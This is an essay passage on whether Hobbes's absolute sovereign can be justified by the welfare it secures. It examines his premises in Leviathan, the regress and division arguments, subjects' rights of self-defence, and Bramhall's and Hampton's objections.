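# Whether Absolute Authority Can Be Justified by the Welfare It Secures

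## The question and the claims it rests on

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who argued that people should submit to a ruler with absolute authority because they will live safer and better lives than under any arrangement that restrains the ruler. This was an unusual defense of absolute rule because it rested on the interests of the people who have to obey, rather than on the ruler's birth or holiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, his method of justifying political arrangements by the agreement that rational people would make deeply influenced later thinkers, while his conclusion has mostly served as a position for them to argue against. His reasoning is harder to dismiss than his conclusion because it starts from a premise most people accept, that a government should be good for those who live under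 it.

### Authority, power and the right to rule

Power is the ability to get people to do what one wants, while authority is a right to command. A mugger with a knife has power over his victim, but the victim owes him nothing and does no wrong by running away if he can. By contrast, when a state sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), it claims to put drivers under a duty, and a driver alone on an empty road has that duty as much as one with a patrol car behind her. Few states could govern for long without power, but if a state had only power, its subjects would owe it no more obedience than the victim owes the mugger.

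Authority can be strong without being absolute. A restaurant manager may set every shift, assign every task and dismiss a waiter on the spot. But she cannot order him to serve spoiled meat, the owner can overrule her, and a tribunal can hear the waiter's complaint. Suppose these limits were removed, so that she could order anything, nobody shared her command, and she alone heard complaints against herself. Her authority would then be absolute, even if she gave the same orders as before, because nobody would have the right to stop her.

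Absolute authority is an undivided right to command, without legal limit, whose holder answers to no human judge. In *Leviathan. The Second Part*, Hobbes calls whoever holds it in a state the sovereign, and says the sovereign must account for his conduct to God and "to none but Him". Hobbes preferred monarchy, but he thought an assembly could hold the same authority. A parliament that nobody could overrule or dismiss would have it as fully as any monarch.

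Welfare means how well people's lives go, and for Hobbes this includes more than survival. He wrote in chapter 17 that people set up states for their own preservation and for "a more contented life". In chapter 30 he added that the safety a sovereign owes the people includes the "other contentments of life" that they can get for themselves by lawful work. The sovereign is to provide for this through good laws and public instruction, not by looking after people one by one. A ruler who kept everyone alive in misery would therefore have failed at the job Hobbes described, although Hobbes gave nobody the right to dismiss such a ruler.

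A ruler can be useful without having any right to be obeyed. A good doctor knows better than her patient what he should eat, and he would be foolish to ignore her, but he would not wrong her by doing so. Her judgement gives him a reason to believe something, but it does not put him under her command. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff wrote, "To claim authority is to claim the right to be obeyed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By obedience he meant doing something because the ruler has said so, whatever one thinks of the order on its merits.

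Political philosophers call a ruler's authority legitimate when the ruler has such a right morally, not just legally. (Sociologists often use the word for a government whose people believe in its right to rule.) A ruler might also do no wrong by giving orders and enforcing them, even though nobody has a duty to obey. An argument from good results might establish only this much. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes and the Scottish philosopher David Hume held that political authority is generally legitimate as long as the state secures enough peace and public benefit. Most theorists think legitimacy requires more than that.

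### The setting

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, the year the English Civil War ended, having set out versions of the same political theory in *The Elements of Law* (1650) and *De Cive* (1642). He thought the country would never have split into armies in 1642 if most of England had not mistakenly believed that king, Lords and Commons each held a share of the sovereign's powers. Jean Bodin, a French jurist who wrote during his own country's wars of religion, had already argued that sovereignty cannot be divided. In 1576 he defined it as absolute and perpetual power, and above all as the power to give law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* explains that he thought a mixed state logically impossible, because if prince, nobles and people all made law, nobody would be a subject and no lawgiver could bind the others. In the later Latin edition he called the result anarchy.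 Yet Bodin's prince had to keep his contracts with his subjects and could not impose new taxes without their consent, except when the survival of the state was at stake. Hobbes's sovereign makes no contract with his subjects and judges for himself how much money to raise.

Royalists could also defend kings by divine right, the doctrine that a king holds his office from God and answers to God alone. Bodin came close to it when he described the prince as God's lieutenant, and the New World Encyclopedia's *Jean Bodin* traces the doctrine's main features to his definition of the sovereign. Hobbes also used the phrase "God's lieutenant" and agreed that the sovereign answers only to God, but he derived the sovereign's title from the subjects' agreement to obey in return for protection. Defenders of divine right liked to compare the king to a father, whose authority seems to come from begetting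 children. Hobbes replied that a parent's dominion rests on the child's consent, and that a child owes obedience to whoever keeps it alive, "preservation of life being the end for which one man becomes subject to another". This theory is awkward for a king. If subjects owe obedience in return for protection, those he can no longer protect may look for it elsewhere, and a successful rebel may supply it. *Leviathan* offended royalists so much that Hobbes had to seek the protection of Oliver Cromwell's republican government.

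### Four premises

Hobbes did not number his premises, but the argument from welfare comes down to four claims:

1. The welfare premise: it is enough to justify an authority that its subjects fare better under it than under any available alternative.
2. The anarchy premise: without a common power, life is a state of war.
3. The collapse premise: divided or limited authority tends to break down into that war.
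4. The interest premise: whoever holds absolute authority has reason enough to use it for the subjects' good.

Philosophers use the term "state of nature" for a condition in which no one has both the recognised authority to settle disputes and the power to enforce the settlement. People in it may have families, friends and a shared religion, but they have no one to turn to when they disagree about who owns a field or who insulted whom, so each acts on his own judgement. Nor can anyone rely on strength, because, as Hobbes observed in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others who feel the same threat. John Locke, writing a generation later, thought that people would do better in the state of nature than under the arbitrary power of an absolute sovereign, so the anarchy premise was disputed early on.

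The conclusion follows by elimination. A people can live with no common power, under divided or limited authority, or under absolute authority. By the anarchy premise, having no common power means war. By the collapse premise, divided or limited authority eventually leads to war too. Only absolute authority remains, and by the interest premise its holder has reason to give the subjects something better than war. Subjects therefore fare best under absolute authority, and by the welfare premise that is enough to justify it.

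The word "available" matters because almost anyone would prefer a limited government that kept the peace for centuries to an absolute one that did the same. Hobbes answers that nobody can count on having such a limited government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hobbes, he reasons that virtually any government is better than civil war, and that all governments except absolute ones are systematically prone to end in it.

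This version of the argument also leaves out a step that Hobbes took. In *Leviathan*, the prospect of peace gives people a motive to covenant with one another to obey, and that covenant creates the sovereign's right. Someone who wants to justify a ruler by welfare alone has to derive the right directly from the benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be done, and that disagreement is a large part of their dispute about the welfare premise.

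### A weak form and a strong form

Hobbes made two different claims about life under an absolute ruler. The weaker one is that even the worst absolute rule is better than civil war. In chapter 18 he imagined a critic who complains that subjects are at the mercy of the sovereign's lusts and passions, and he replied that the greatest hardship people in general can suffer under any government is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. This claim allows that rulers may be greedy and cruel.

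The strong form of the claim is that an absolute ruler will govern well. Hobbes gave his reason in chapter 19: "in monarchy the private interest is the same with the public", because no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight his enemies. He thought that whoever is in power will mostly put private interest first when it conflicts with the public interest, so the strong form depends on the two seldom conflicting. He admitted that they sometimes do, since a monarch can strip a subject of everything he owns to enrich a favourite or a flatterer, and he called this inconvenience great and inevitable. His defence was that assemblies do the same and have more favourites. That may answer someone who would prefer an absolute assembly, but not someone who would prefer a ruler with limits.

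The weak form of the case for absolute authority depends far more on the collapse premise than the strong form does. Someone who holds only the weak form claims that absolute rule is better than war. To prefer it to a limited government that works, he must also show that limited government is so likely to end in war that even a bad absolute ruler is the safer choice. On the strong form, if absolute rulers govern very well, absolute rule might be best even where limited governments usually survive. Evidence that absolute rulers often govern badly would therefore damage the strong form without refuting the weak one. To refute the weak form, a critic would need an example of an absolute ruler under whom people fared worse than in a civil war, which would be difficult but not impossible to find.

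### What could test the premises

Hobbes would have objected to some of this testing. In chapter 20 he answered the complaint that no people had ever acknowledged such power in a ruler by saying that the practice of people who have never studied the principles of government proves nothing. If everyone in the world built houses on sand, it would not follow that they ought to. He held that making commonwealths has fixed rules, as arithmetic and geometry do. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers what people should do from what they have done. But the anarchy, collapse and interest premises are claims about how people behave under certain conditions, and they can turn out false, so the reply does not exempt them from testing. Hobbes himself used the historical record when it supported him. In the same passage he asked where there had ever been a kingdom long free from sedition and civil war,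 and he claimed that in lasting commonwealths the subjects never disputed the sovereign's power.

People who have lived without a state provide a test of the anarchy premise. Hobbes offered three cases: sovereigns, who have no common power above them; some peoples of America, who he believed had no government; and countries that had fallen into civil war. These cases are very different. A civil war shows what happens when a state breaks down, which may be much worse than never having had one, so archaeology and anthropology bear on the premise more directly than the English Civil War does. Game theorists have studied the related question of why rational people without a common power would fight at all.

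One country's civil war is weak evidence for the collapse premise too. A proper test would compare many countries over long periods to see whether divided or limited governments fall into civil war more often than absolute ones. Close reading of Hobbes also helps. He argued that the sovereign's powers fail when different people hold them, but it is not obvious whether his reasons show that such a government must fail or only that it can.

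More kinds of evidence bear on the interest premise than on any other. Formal models can predict what a self-interested ruler would do with his subjects' wealth if nobody could stop him. History and cross-country statistics can show how people have fared under such rulers, and small-scale experiments can show how people use power over others.

None of this can settle the welfare premise, which only moral argument can do. Even if every measurement supported Hobbes, and people under absolute rulers were safer, richer and more contented than anyone else, a subject could still ask why this gives the ruler a right to command her, when her doctor's good advice gives the doctor no such right.

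## Hobbes's argument from peace to absolute authority

Hobbes would have told this subject that she herself gave the ruler his right. On his account, she and everyone around her agreed to obey one ruler because the alternative was war. He makes most of the argument in chapters 13 to 21 of *Leviathan* and fills in parts of it in chapters 29 and 30. He first explains why people without a ruler would fight even if most of them wanted to be left alone.

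### Why people without a ruler fight

In chapter 13 (*Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes begins from a rough equality between people. Nobody is so strong that others cannot kill him. Hobbes thought people were even closer in practical wisdom, because it comes from experience, which people gain about equally in equal time. He argues, half-jokingly, that almost everyone believes he is wiser than most people, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than everybody being content with his share. This equality gives everyone hope of getting what he wants, so if two people want the same field and only one can have it, neither gives up at once and they become enemies.

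Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Competition leads people to attack for gain, and distrust leads them to attack for safety. Glory leads them to fight over trifles, such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion", that they take as signs of contempt.

Distrust matters most to the argument because it can make even peaceable people fight. Suppose two farmers live on either side of a river, with no court or constable. Each has enough land and would rather farm than fight. But each knows that the other could cross at night with a few friends, kill him and take the harvest. A promise would not help much, since neither would be punished for breaking it. Either farmer could remove the danger by attacking first, and he might be killed if he waits. Each can also guess that the other is reasoning the same way, which gives him another reason not to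 wait. Hobbes calls attacking first "anticipation", and he says there is no more reasonable way for a person to make himself safe.

A person who anticipates cannot stop at one neighbour. He has to go on mastering others until he sees no power left great enough to endanger him. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who would happily have stayed "within modest bounds" then have to expand too, because they could not hold out for long by defence alone. He therefore does not need to assume that everyone is greedy or cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still disagree about what he thought the underlying problem was. He may have meant that people are shortsighted, that pride and envy overrule the judgement of at least a few, or that fully rational people are trapped, like the two farmers, in a situation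 where the best choice for each makes everyone worse off.

Hobbes considers people to be at war whenever others are known to be ready to fight and there is no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This makes the anarchy premise easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a valley with no ruler could go years without a killing and still be at war by this definition. But the misery Hobbes describes, with no farming, trade, building or learning, and a life "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short", would follow only if people were so insecure that work was pointless, which a tendency to fight does not guarantee.

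Hobbes expected some readers to find this far-fetched, so he asked them to look at their own habits. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests even against his own children and servants, although his country has laws and officers to enforce them. He need not expect everyone to rob him to do this, only fear that somebody might, and on Hobbes's argument fear of a few is enough to start conflict. Sovereigns are a harder case for Hobbes. They face each other with forts, guns and spies and have no common power above them, yet he admits that their state of war does not produce the same misery. His explanation is that rulers keep their subjects' industry going.

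### From fear to a covenant

Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life also give people a reason to stop fighting. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes says that everyone in the state of nature has a right to do whatever he judges will keep him alive. Since almost anything might help, everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". Hobbes argues that it is rational to seek peace, and therefore to give up this right if others will do so too.

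Hobbes calls a contract a covenant when at least one party has to trust the other to perform later. Whoever performs first in the state of nature has no assurance that the other will follow, and so he "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes concludes that any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, and in chapter 17 he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Once a common power can compel both sides, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the covenant holds.

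He then considers less drastic ways of becoming safe. A few families could band together, but a small addition of strength on the other side would be enough to defeat them, which would tempt someone to attack. A great multitude could unite without a ruler, but its members would disagree about how to use their strength, and a very few who did agree could subdue them. If a large number of people could keep the peace with no common power, he says, all mankind could do it, and nobody would need a government. People could also follow one commander for a single war, but their interests would divide them again afterward. Bees and ants live together without a government, but Hobbes says that, unlike people, they do not compete for honour, think themselves better fitted to govern than those in charge, or have the power of speech, which people use to make good look like evil.

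His own solution is a covenant in which each person promises every other to obey one man or one assembly and to authorise whatever that ruler does, on condition that the other does the same. Hobbes explained authorisation in chapter 16 (*Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* in Standard Ebooks' edition). When an attorney signs a contract on her client's instructions, the client has to honour it as if he had signed it himself. Hobbes calls the attorney the "actor" and the client the "author", because the client owns what she does. Her authority is the right to act that he has given her. A common representative also turns a crowd into a single body, and Hobbes thought that body's unity lay entirely in the representative.

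The client can limit the attorney's commission, for instance by telling her not to sell below a certain price, and then he owns only what she does within that limit. Or he can give her unlimited authority, "without stint". Hobbes says that subjects authorise all of the sovereign's actions, which makes the sovereign's authority unlimited. But authorisation does not have to be unlimited, since Hobbes's own chapter allows for limited commissions. To get to absolute authority, he also needs a reason why people who want peace should not withhold some powers from the sovereign.

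### What the sovereign may do

In chapter 18 Hobbes argues that the most important consequence of the covenant is that the sovereign is not a party to it. The subjects promise each other to obey him, but he promises them nothing. Hobbes argues that the sovereign could not have made a binding promise even if he had wanted to. He could not have contracted with the people as a body, because they did not yet form one. If he had contracted with each of them separately, any act that a subject later called a breach would have been that subject's own act, since the subject had authorised it. And if some people said he had broken his promise while others denied it, there would be no judge to decide between them, so they would have to settle the dispute by force.

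It follows that the sovereign cannot treat a subject unjustly. Hobbes defines injustice in chapter 15 (Standard Ebooks, *Of Other Laws of Nature*) as the failure to perform a covenant, and a sovereign who has made no covenant has none to break. Authorisation leads to the same result, because a subject who complains of an injury from the sovereign is complaining of something he did himself. Hobbes allows that sovereigns can commit "iniquity" by breaking the law of nature. His example in chapter 21 is King David, who had an innocent subject, Uriah, put to death. Hobbes says that David wronged God but not Uriah, who had given him the right to do as he pleased. Hobbes presents this as an ordinary application of his theory, though many readers will see it as a reason to reject the theory.

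The subjects may not depose or punish the sovereign, or replace monarchy with another form of government, without his permission. Someone who voted against the sovereign has to obey too, because by joining the assembly he tacitly agreed to accept what the majority decided. If he never joined, he can either submit or remain in the state of war, where anyone may kill him without injustice.

Hobbes then argues that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means. One of his earlier examples, in chapter 14, is that a man who sells a mill cannot turn away the stream that drives it. The purpose of the covenant is peace and defence, so the sovereign has a right to whatever these require. From this Hobbes derives many powers, including the power to raise armies and taxes, decide lawsuits, appoint ministers, make the rules of property, and examine books before publication.

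A right to the necessary means does not by itself include a right to be the sole judge of what is necessary. A builder may have a right to the materials for a house without being the only person entitled to say how much timber it needs. Hobbes connects the two rights with the argument about private judgement. If subjects could decide for themselves whether a tax or a war was necessary, those who thought it was not would refuse to contribute, and subjects would again live among people who act on their own opinions.

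### Why the powers cannot be divided

Hobbes says the sovereign can safely give some powers to others, such as coining money, managing the estates of orphaned heirs and buying first in markets. The essential powers have to stay together because each is useless without the rest. A judge with no army behind him can only give advice. An army with no taxes to pay for it will not last, and without courts, people will settle quarrels over land by force, however large the army is. The power over doctrine belongs with the others because preachers can frighten people with punishments worse than death. If the sovereign gives this power away, Hobbes says, the fear of spirits will drive people into rebellion.

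In chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* in Standard Ebooks' edition, Hobbes applies this to mixed monarchy. He describes an arrangement that fits England, in which a general assembly holds the power of taxation, one man commands the army, and laws require the agreement of both and of a third party. He considers this three factions rather than a government, and compares it to a man he had once seen who had another man growing out of his side. In chapter 16 he similarly argues that if three men or assemblies can each veto the others, together they will often be unable to speak, especially in time of war.

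Hobbes needs to explain how a government's inability to act leads to civil war. His best explanation concerns money. A ruler sees a danger coming, but his subjects will not pay to meet it because they believe their property rights hold even against him. He does without the money for as long as he can, then uses legal stratagems to raise small sums. When these are not enough, he must take the money by force or perish. English readers in 1651 would easily have thought of Charles I.

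Hobbes also says that when a ruler starts with too little power and later tries to recover the rest, the attempt looks unjust, even if public safety requires it, and foreign rulers are glad to help those who resist. He says this is how the Pope came to support Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French to support the barons against King John. He blames the civil wars that ended the Roman republic on the fact that neither the senate nor the people claimed the whole power. Hobbes picked these cases because they ended badly, so they illustrate how the mechanism could work but are not evidence of how often divided governments end this way.

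### Why the powers cannot be limited

Hobbes also rejects the proposal that one person or assembly should hold all these powers but be subject to the law. Suppose a law forbids the ruler to imprison anyone without trial. If he is really subject to this law, someone must be able to decide whether he has broken it and punish him if he has. Hobbes says this sets a judge over the sovereign, "which is to make a new sovereign". The new sovereign would need a judge over him for the same reason, and that judge would need another, without end.

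If the chain of judges stops at a person or body whom nobody else can judge, that person or body has absolute authority. Hobbes applies this to Sparta, where the kings could lead armies but magistrates called ephors could limit them. He concludes that the ephors were sovereign. If the chain never stops, no decision is ever final. The remaining possibility is that the subjects judge for themselves whether the ruler has broken the law. But they will disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and they may have to fight to settle the matter or find that their government can no longer act.

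This argument, which philosophers call the regress argument, concludes that there are no limited governments. That is a stranger conclusion than that of the argument about division, which is that limited governments are dangerous. Hobbes's reason is that a seemingly limited government either has an absolute sovereign somewhere inside it or has no sovereign at all. If he is right, a critic cannot refute him just by pointing to a seemingly limited government that has kept the peace, since he can reply that its real sovereign is whoever makes the final decisions.

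### The objection about the ruler's passions

At the end of chapter 18, Hobbes answers the critic who fears the ruler's lusts and "other irregular passions". He first observes that people blame the form of government they live under, whether monarchy or assembly. But any government strong enough to protect its subjects has the same power, so changing its form would still leave them exposed.

His first reply is that even the worst government is better for "the people in general" than civil war. The qualification matters because war threatens nearly everyone, while a bad ruler usually ruins only some. But the reply offers nothing to those he does ruin, such as Uriah, who could hardly have fared worse in a civil war.

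The second reply is that rulers do not gain from harming their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". When a ruler does press hard on them, Hobbes blames the subjects. They resist paying for their own defence, so the ruler has to take what he can in peacetime to be ready for a sudden emergency. Hobbes compares their passions and self-love to magnifying glasses that make every small payment look like a great grievance. They lack moral and civil science, which would work like a telescope and show them the distant miseries that the payments prevent.

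This is a decent answer to a complaint about taxes, but it does not really answer the objection. The critic worried about a ruler's passions, and Hobbes replies by describing the ruler's interests. In the next chapter, Hobbes says that people's passions are commonly stronger than their reason. A ruler could therefore have excellent reasons to treat his subjects well and still treat them badly out of anger or vanity.

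Near the end of chapter 20, Hobbes again argues that people may imagine many evil consequences of unlimited power, but the consequence of not having it, perpetual war of everyone against his neighbour, is much worse. He also goes further than in chapter 18, claiming that no commonwealth suffers any great inconvenience except through its subjects' disobedience. This claim is hard to reconcile with chapter 19, where he admitted that a monarch might take everything a subject owns and give it to a favourite, since that subject need not have disobeyed anyone.

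### The monarch's interest

In chapter 19, Hobbes expects people in power to put their private interest first, so he asks where this selfishness will do the least harm. He thinks a monarch prospers only if his subjects do, whereas a corrupt or ambitious member of an assembly may add more to his private fortune through treacherous advice or even a civil war than through the country's prosperity.

Hobbes also argues that monarchy has some practical advantages. A monarch can take advice in secret from people who know the subject. His decisions are also more stable than those of an assembly, which may reverse itself the next day because a few members stayed at home. And he cannot disagree with himself out of envy, as the members of an assembly can with each other, even to the point of civil war.

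Hobbes concedes other drawbacks of monarchy besides favourites. The crown may pass to a child, so that others govern in the child's name and rivals fight over who should do so. A king may also leave his kingdom to a foreigner, who may oppress people he does not understand. Hobbes has an answer to each, but his answers do not show that these drawbacks are rare. He blames the struggle over a regency on the ambition of subjects, and foreign oppression on rulers who do not know the true rules of politics. He also compares a large assembly to a child, because it has to follow whatever its majority advises, good or bad.

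The claim that the monarch's interest is the same as the public's depends on what the monarch needs. A king who needs subjects strong enough to fight his enemies has a reason to care about them as a group, but he could ruin a single family without weakening the kingdom. This reason also lasts only while he needs them. If a king drew his revenue from a silver mine and hired his soldiers abroad, he could be rich and powerful even if his subjects were poor and weak.

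### The duty to procure the people's safety

Hobbes relies on duty as well as self-interest. The law of nature obliges the sovereign to secure the people's safety, though he answers for it only to God. Hobbes details what this duty requires in chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative* in Standard Ebooks' edition. Courts should treat rich and poor alike, and taxes should fall on what people consume. The state should support those who cannot work, instead of leaving them to private charity, and force the able-bodied to work.

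The sovereign should also make good laws, which for Hobbes are laws that are clear and that the people need for their own good. He distinguishes good laws from just ones, since he thinks no law can be unjust, any more than the rules of a game can be unjust to players who have all agreed to them. A law that benefited only the sovereign would not be good, though Hobbes doubts such a law could exist, because "the good of the sovereign and people cannot be separated". So Hobbes has a standard for calling a ruler's laws bad, but he gives no human being the right to enforce it.

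Part of the sovereign's duty is to keep all the essential powers, because without them he could not protect anyone. He therefore may not accept limits on them, even if he wants to. A king who agreed to obey his own laws, or gave up the final say in the courts, would be failing his people.

Chapter 30 also gives the sovereign a motive to govern well that has little to do with God or tax revenue, namely the fear of rebellion. Hobbes warns that if great men can hurt ordinary people with impunity, they will become insolent, and the people will come to hate them and try to pull them down, even if the commonwealth falls too. He recalls that the Romans drove out their king, Tarquin, and ended the monarchy because of something one of his sons had done. Hobbes thinks nobody has a right to rebel, but people rebel anyway, and a sensible sovereign's fear of this restrains his conduct without limiting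 his authority.

### Consent or welfare

Hobbes thought that the sovereign has his right, and his subjects must obey him, because they authorised him and not because they are better off under him. He says in chapter 21 that nobody has an obligation "which ariseth not from some act of his own", because people are by nature equally free. The subjects' welfare was their reason for authorising the sovereign.

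Some cases in chapter 20 show that consent matters. Victory in war gives a conqueror no right over the people he has beaten until they promise to obey him in return for their lives and bodily liberty. A captive in chains has made no such promise, so he owes his captor nothing and may justly escape or even kill the captor. Presumably, good treatment would not change this.

Welfare provides the motive for submission and also determines its extent. Hobbes holds that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it. If someone's words seem to give away the thing he was trying to secure, we should conclude that he did not understand them. This is why nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. Hobbes also uses the purpose of the covenant to decide what subjects owe. A man whom the sovereign orders into battle may send a capable substitute, but he has to fight when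 the defence of the country needs everyone at once. The duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect his subjects. Odzuck (2024), in *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile*, describes the apparent contradiction between the unconditional submission of chapter 17 and the liberties of chapter 21 as the most serious of the puzzles about authorisation.

The power to punish is an awkward case for the consent theory. In chapter 18 Hobbes says that a rebel whom the sovereign punishes is the author of his own punishment. In chapter 28 he says that subjects never gave the sovereign a right to punish them, because nobody can give away the right to resist violence. The sovereign instead uses his own original right to do whatever he thinks necessary, which he kept when everyone else laid theirs down. On this second account, the subjects' consent only removes obstacles to the sovereign's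 right to punish and does not create it.

Consent also becomes very easy to give. Hobbes holds that people who submit to a conqueror out of fear have validly consented, since those who set up a sovereign by agreement also act from fear, in their case of one another. He even treats an infant as having promised obedience to whoever keeps it alive. The infant has promised nothing, so its duty to obey seems to rest entirely on the benefit it receives. A defender of absolute rule who drops the covenant and relies on welfare alone is therefore closer to Hobbes than he may seem. But he still has to explain why a well-fed captive, whom Hobbes considers free to leave, should stay and obey.

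## Whether Hobbes's conclusion follows from his premises

Hobbes gives ordinary subjects some of the captive's freedom too. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan* he lists commands they may refuse without injustice, and since the 1650s critics have argued that these exceptions ruin his case for absolute authority. Evidence about civil wars or the conduct of kings would not refute these critics, because someone could believe everything Hobbes says about life without a ruler and still deny that people should, or even can, submit without limit to one.

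### What subjects may refuse

According to Hobbes, a justly condemned man may refuse the sovereign's order to kill or wound himself, and may fight off those who come to do it. Nobody has to obey an order to go without food, air or medicine. A suspect need not confess without a promise of pardon. A soldier who runs from battle out of fear is a coward but does no injustice, unless he enlisted or took pay. Schrock (1991), in *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan*, credits Hobbes with being the first political thinker to give the guilty a right to resist lawful punishment, and thinks this right caused a crisis in Hobbes's theory.

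Hobbes saw no contradiction between the sovereign's right to kill a subject and the subject's right to resist. A subject who authorises all the sovereign's actions has in effect said "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please", but he has not said that he will do the killing himself. Neither wrongs the other by exercising his right, because Hobbes uses "right" to mean only a liberty to do something or not to do it. Two runners in a race are each at liberty to win, and neither has a duty to let the other past.

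Hobbes extends this liberty to rebels. If many people have already resisted the sovereign unjustly and expect to die for it, they may join together and defend one another. Starting the rebellion was unjust, but fighting on merely to stay alive is no new injustice. The sovereign can end this liberty by offering a pardon. Once the sovereign can no longer protect his subjects, they give their obedience to protection "wheresoever a man seeth it", in his own sword or someone else's.

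### The "rebel's catechism"

John Bramhall, the royalist bishop of Derry, said that *Leviathan* deserved to be called a rebel's catechism, joking that it could teach rebels their duties as a catechism teaches church doctrine. He had argued with Hobbes for years, and he attacked Hobbes's religion and politics in an appendix to *Castigations of Mr. Hobbes his last animadversions in the case concerning liberty*. In the preface he accused Hobbes of "tripping up his own heels by his contradictions". Hobbes complained in *An Answer to a Book Published by Dr. Bramhall* that the bishop had picked sentences out of *Leviathan* and printed them without their proofs.

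Besides the right of self-defence, another ground for the charge was that Hobbes seemed to let force decide who rules. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, reports that several critics took Hobbes to imply that any rebels who raised a greater force than the sovereign's and used it successfully would gain the right to rule. Malcolm calls this quite false, because Hobbes believed in moral rules that apply to everyone.

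Suppose a duke raises an army against his king. On Hobbes's account, the duke acts unjustly from the start. But if the king refuses to pardon the duke's men, they may fight on to save their lives. If they win, and the duke can protect people while the king cannot, the king's subjects no longer owe the king anything and may submit to the duke. Hobbes therefore never tells anyone to rebel, but he has little to say against a rebellion once it is under way. He does warn in chapter 15 that nobody can reasonably expect to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel against him. However, this warning is about the odds, which a duke with a large enough army may think are good.

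Bramhall's phrase was unfair in one respect. Parliament's supporters could say that Charles I held his crown on conditions and had broken them. A review of Susanne Sreedhar's book *Hobbes on Resistance* points out that Hobbes's covenant removes this usual justification for collective resistance, because his sovereign has promised the people nothing. Another review of the book suggests a fairer version of Bramhall's charge. Hobbes would have denied that subjects have a right to rebel, but his principles might commit him to one.

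### Hampton's argument

The philosopher Jean Hampton turned this suspicion into a detailed argument in her book *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). In its chapter *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument* (1987) she leaves aside whether his premises are true and asks only whether his conclusion follows from them. She takes it as a good sign of failure that so few readers come away from *Leviathan* as convinced absolutists. That is weak evidence, since they may simply have rejected the premises. But her main argument uses claims that Hobbes made himself:

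1. People submit to a sovereign in order to survive.
2. They therefore keep the right to defend their lives, because giving it up would defeat the purpose of submitting.
3. To use this right, each of them has to judge when obedience threatens her survival.
4. Each therefore obeys only as long as she judges that obeying is compatible with surviving.
5. The sovereign's authority therefore rests on his subjects' continuing judgement, and it is not absolute.

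The third step is hard to avoid. If the sovereign had the last word on whether a command endangered someone's life, he could cancel that person's right of self-defence by declaring that it did not. Subjects must therefore be able to judge the danger for themselves, as a man facing execution can without the king's agreement.

If people cannot hand over their judgement about their own survival, this undermines Hobbes's case for an absolute sovereign as well as limiting the sovereign's powers. He argued that people who act on their own judgement of their safety will end up fighting, and that they can escape only by letting one ruler judge for them all. But if they still judge for themselves after setting up a sovereign, then either they are still at war, and an absolute sovereign does not bring peace, or people who keep this judgement can live in peace, and do not need an absolute sovereign.

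Hampton's alternative depends on the difference between giving power away and lending it. A woman who sells her shop has no say in how the new owner runs it. If she hires a manager instead, he runs it on her behalf, and she can tell him to stop even after leaving him alone for years. Pomona College's *Hobbes’s Social Contract* points out that in the covenant of chapter 17, Hobbes's subjects both give up their right of governing themselves, which resembles the sale, and authorise the sovereign to act for them, which resembles the hiring. According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), Hampton compares a subject who has given everything away to a slave with a master, and one who has only authorised a ruler to a principal with an agent. She concludes that Hobbes's premises do not allow the first relationship, because his subjects cannot give away the right of self-defence. She then uses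 neglected passages in his work to reconstruct a fallback position in which people appoint a ruler with limited power.

This conclusion is a little too quick. Someone can sell a house and keep a right to walk across the garden, and it is still a sale. For Hampton's argument to succeed, the right that subjects keep must be so broad that the transfer of everything else depends on it. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger calls the right of self-defence "virtually boundless". This is a defensible description, because orders about taxes, weapons, food, medicine and military service can all affect whether someone survives. A right to disobey whenever one judges one's life to be at risk could therefore extend to everything that subjects had transferred.

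Zenzinger raises a different difficulty for Hampton's reading, on which people in the state of nature fight because some are too short-sighted to see that cooperation would benefit them in the long run, and the prudent ones cannot tell whom to trust. Short-sighted people would be bad at choosing a ruler. Whether they bargained or voted repeatedly, they would consider only the current round and refuse to give way. But if everyone were prudent, there would be no war to escape. Zenzinger thinks Hampton's fallback does not avoid this problem, and the problem does seem to give Hobbes a reply. People who cannot see the long-term benefit of keeping a promise to a neighbour may also fail to see why they should pay a tax now for an army they will need in ten years. If they can dismiss their ruler, they may dismiss him for doing his job. This is a reason to leave the decision to the more prudent, or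 to make it slow and difficult, but it does not show that nobody should be able to make it.

### How much the right of self-defence takes away

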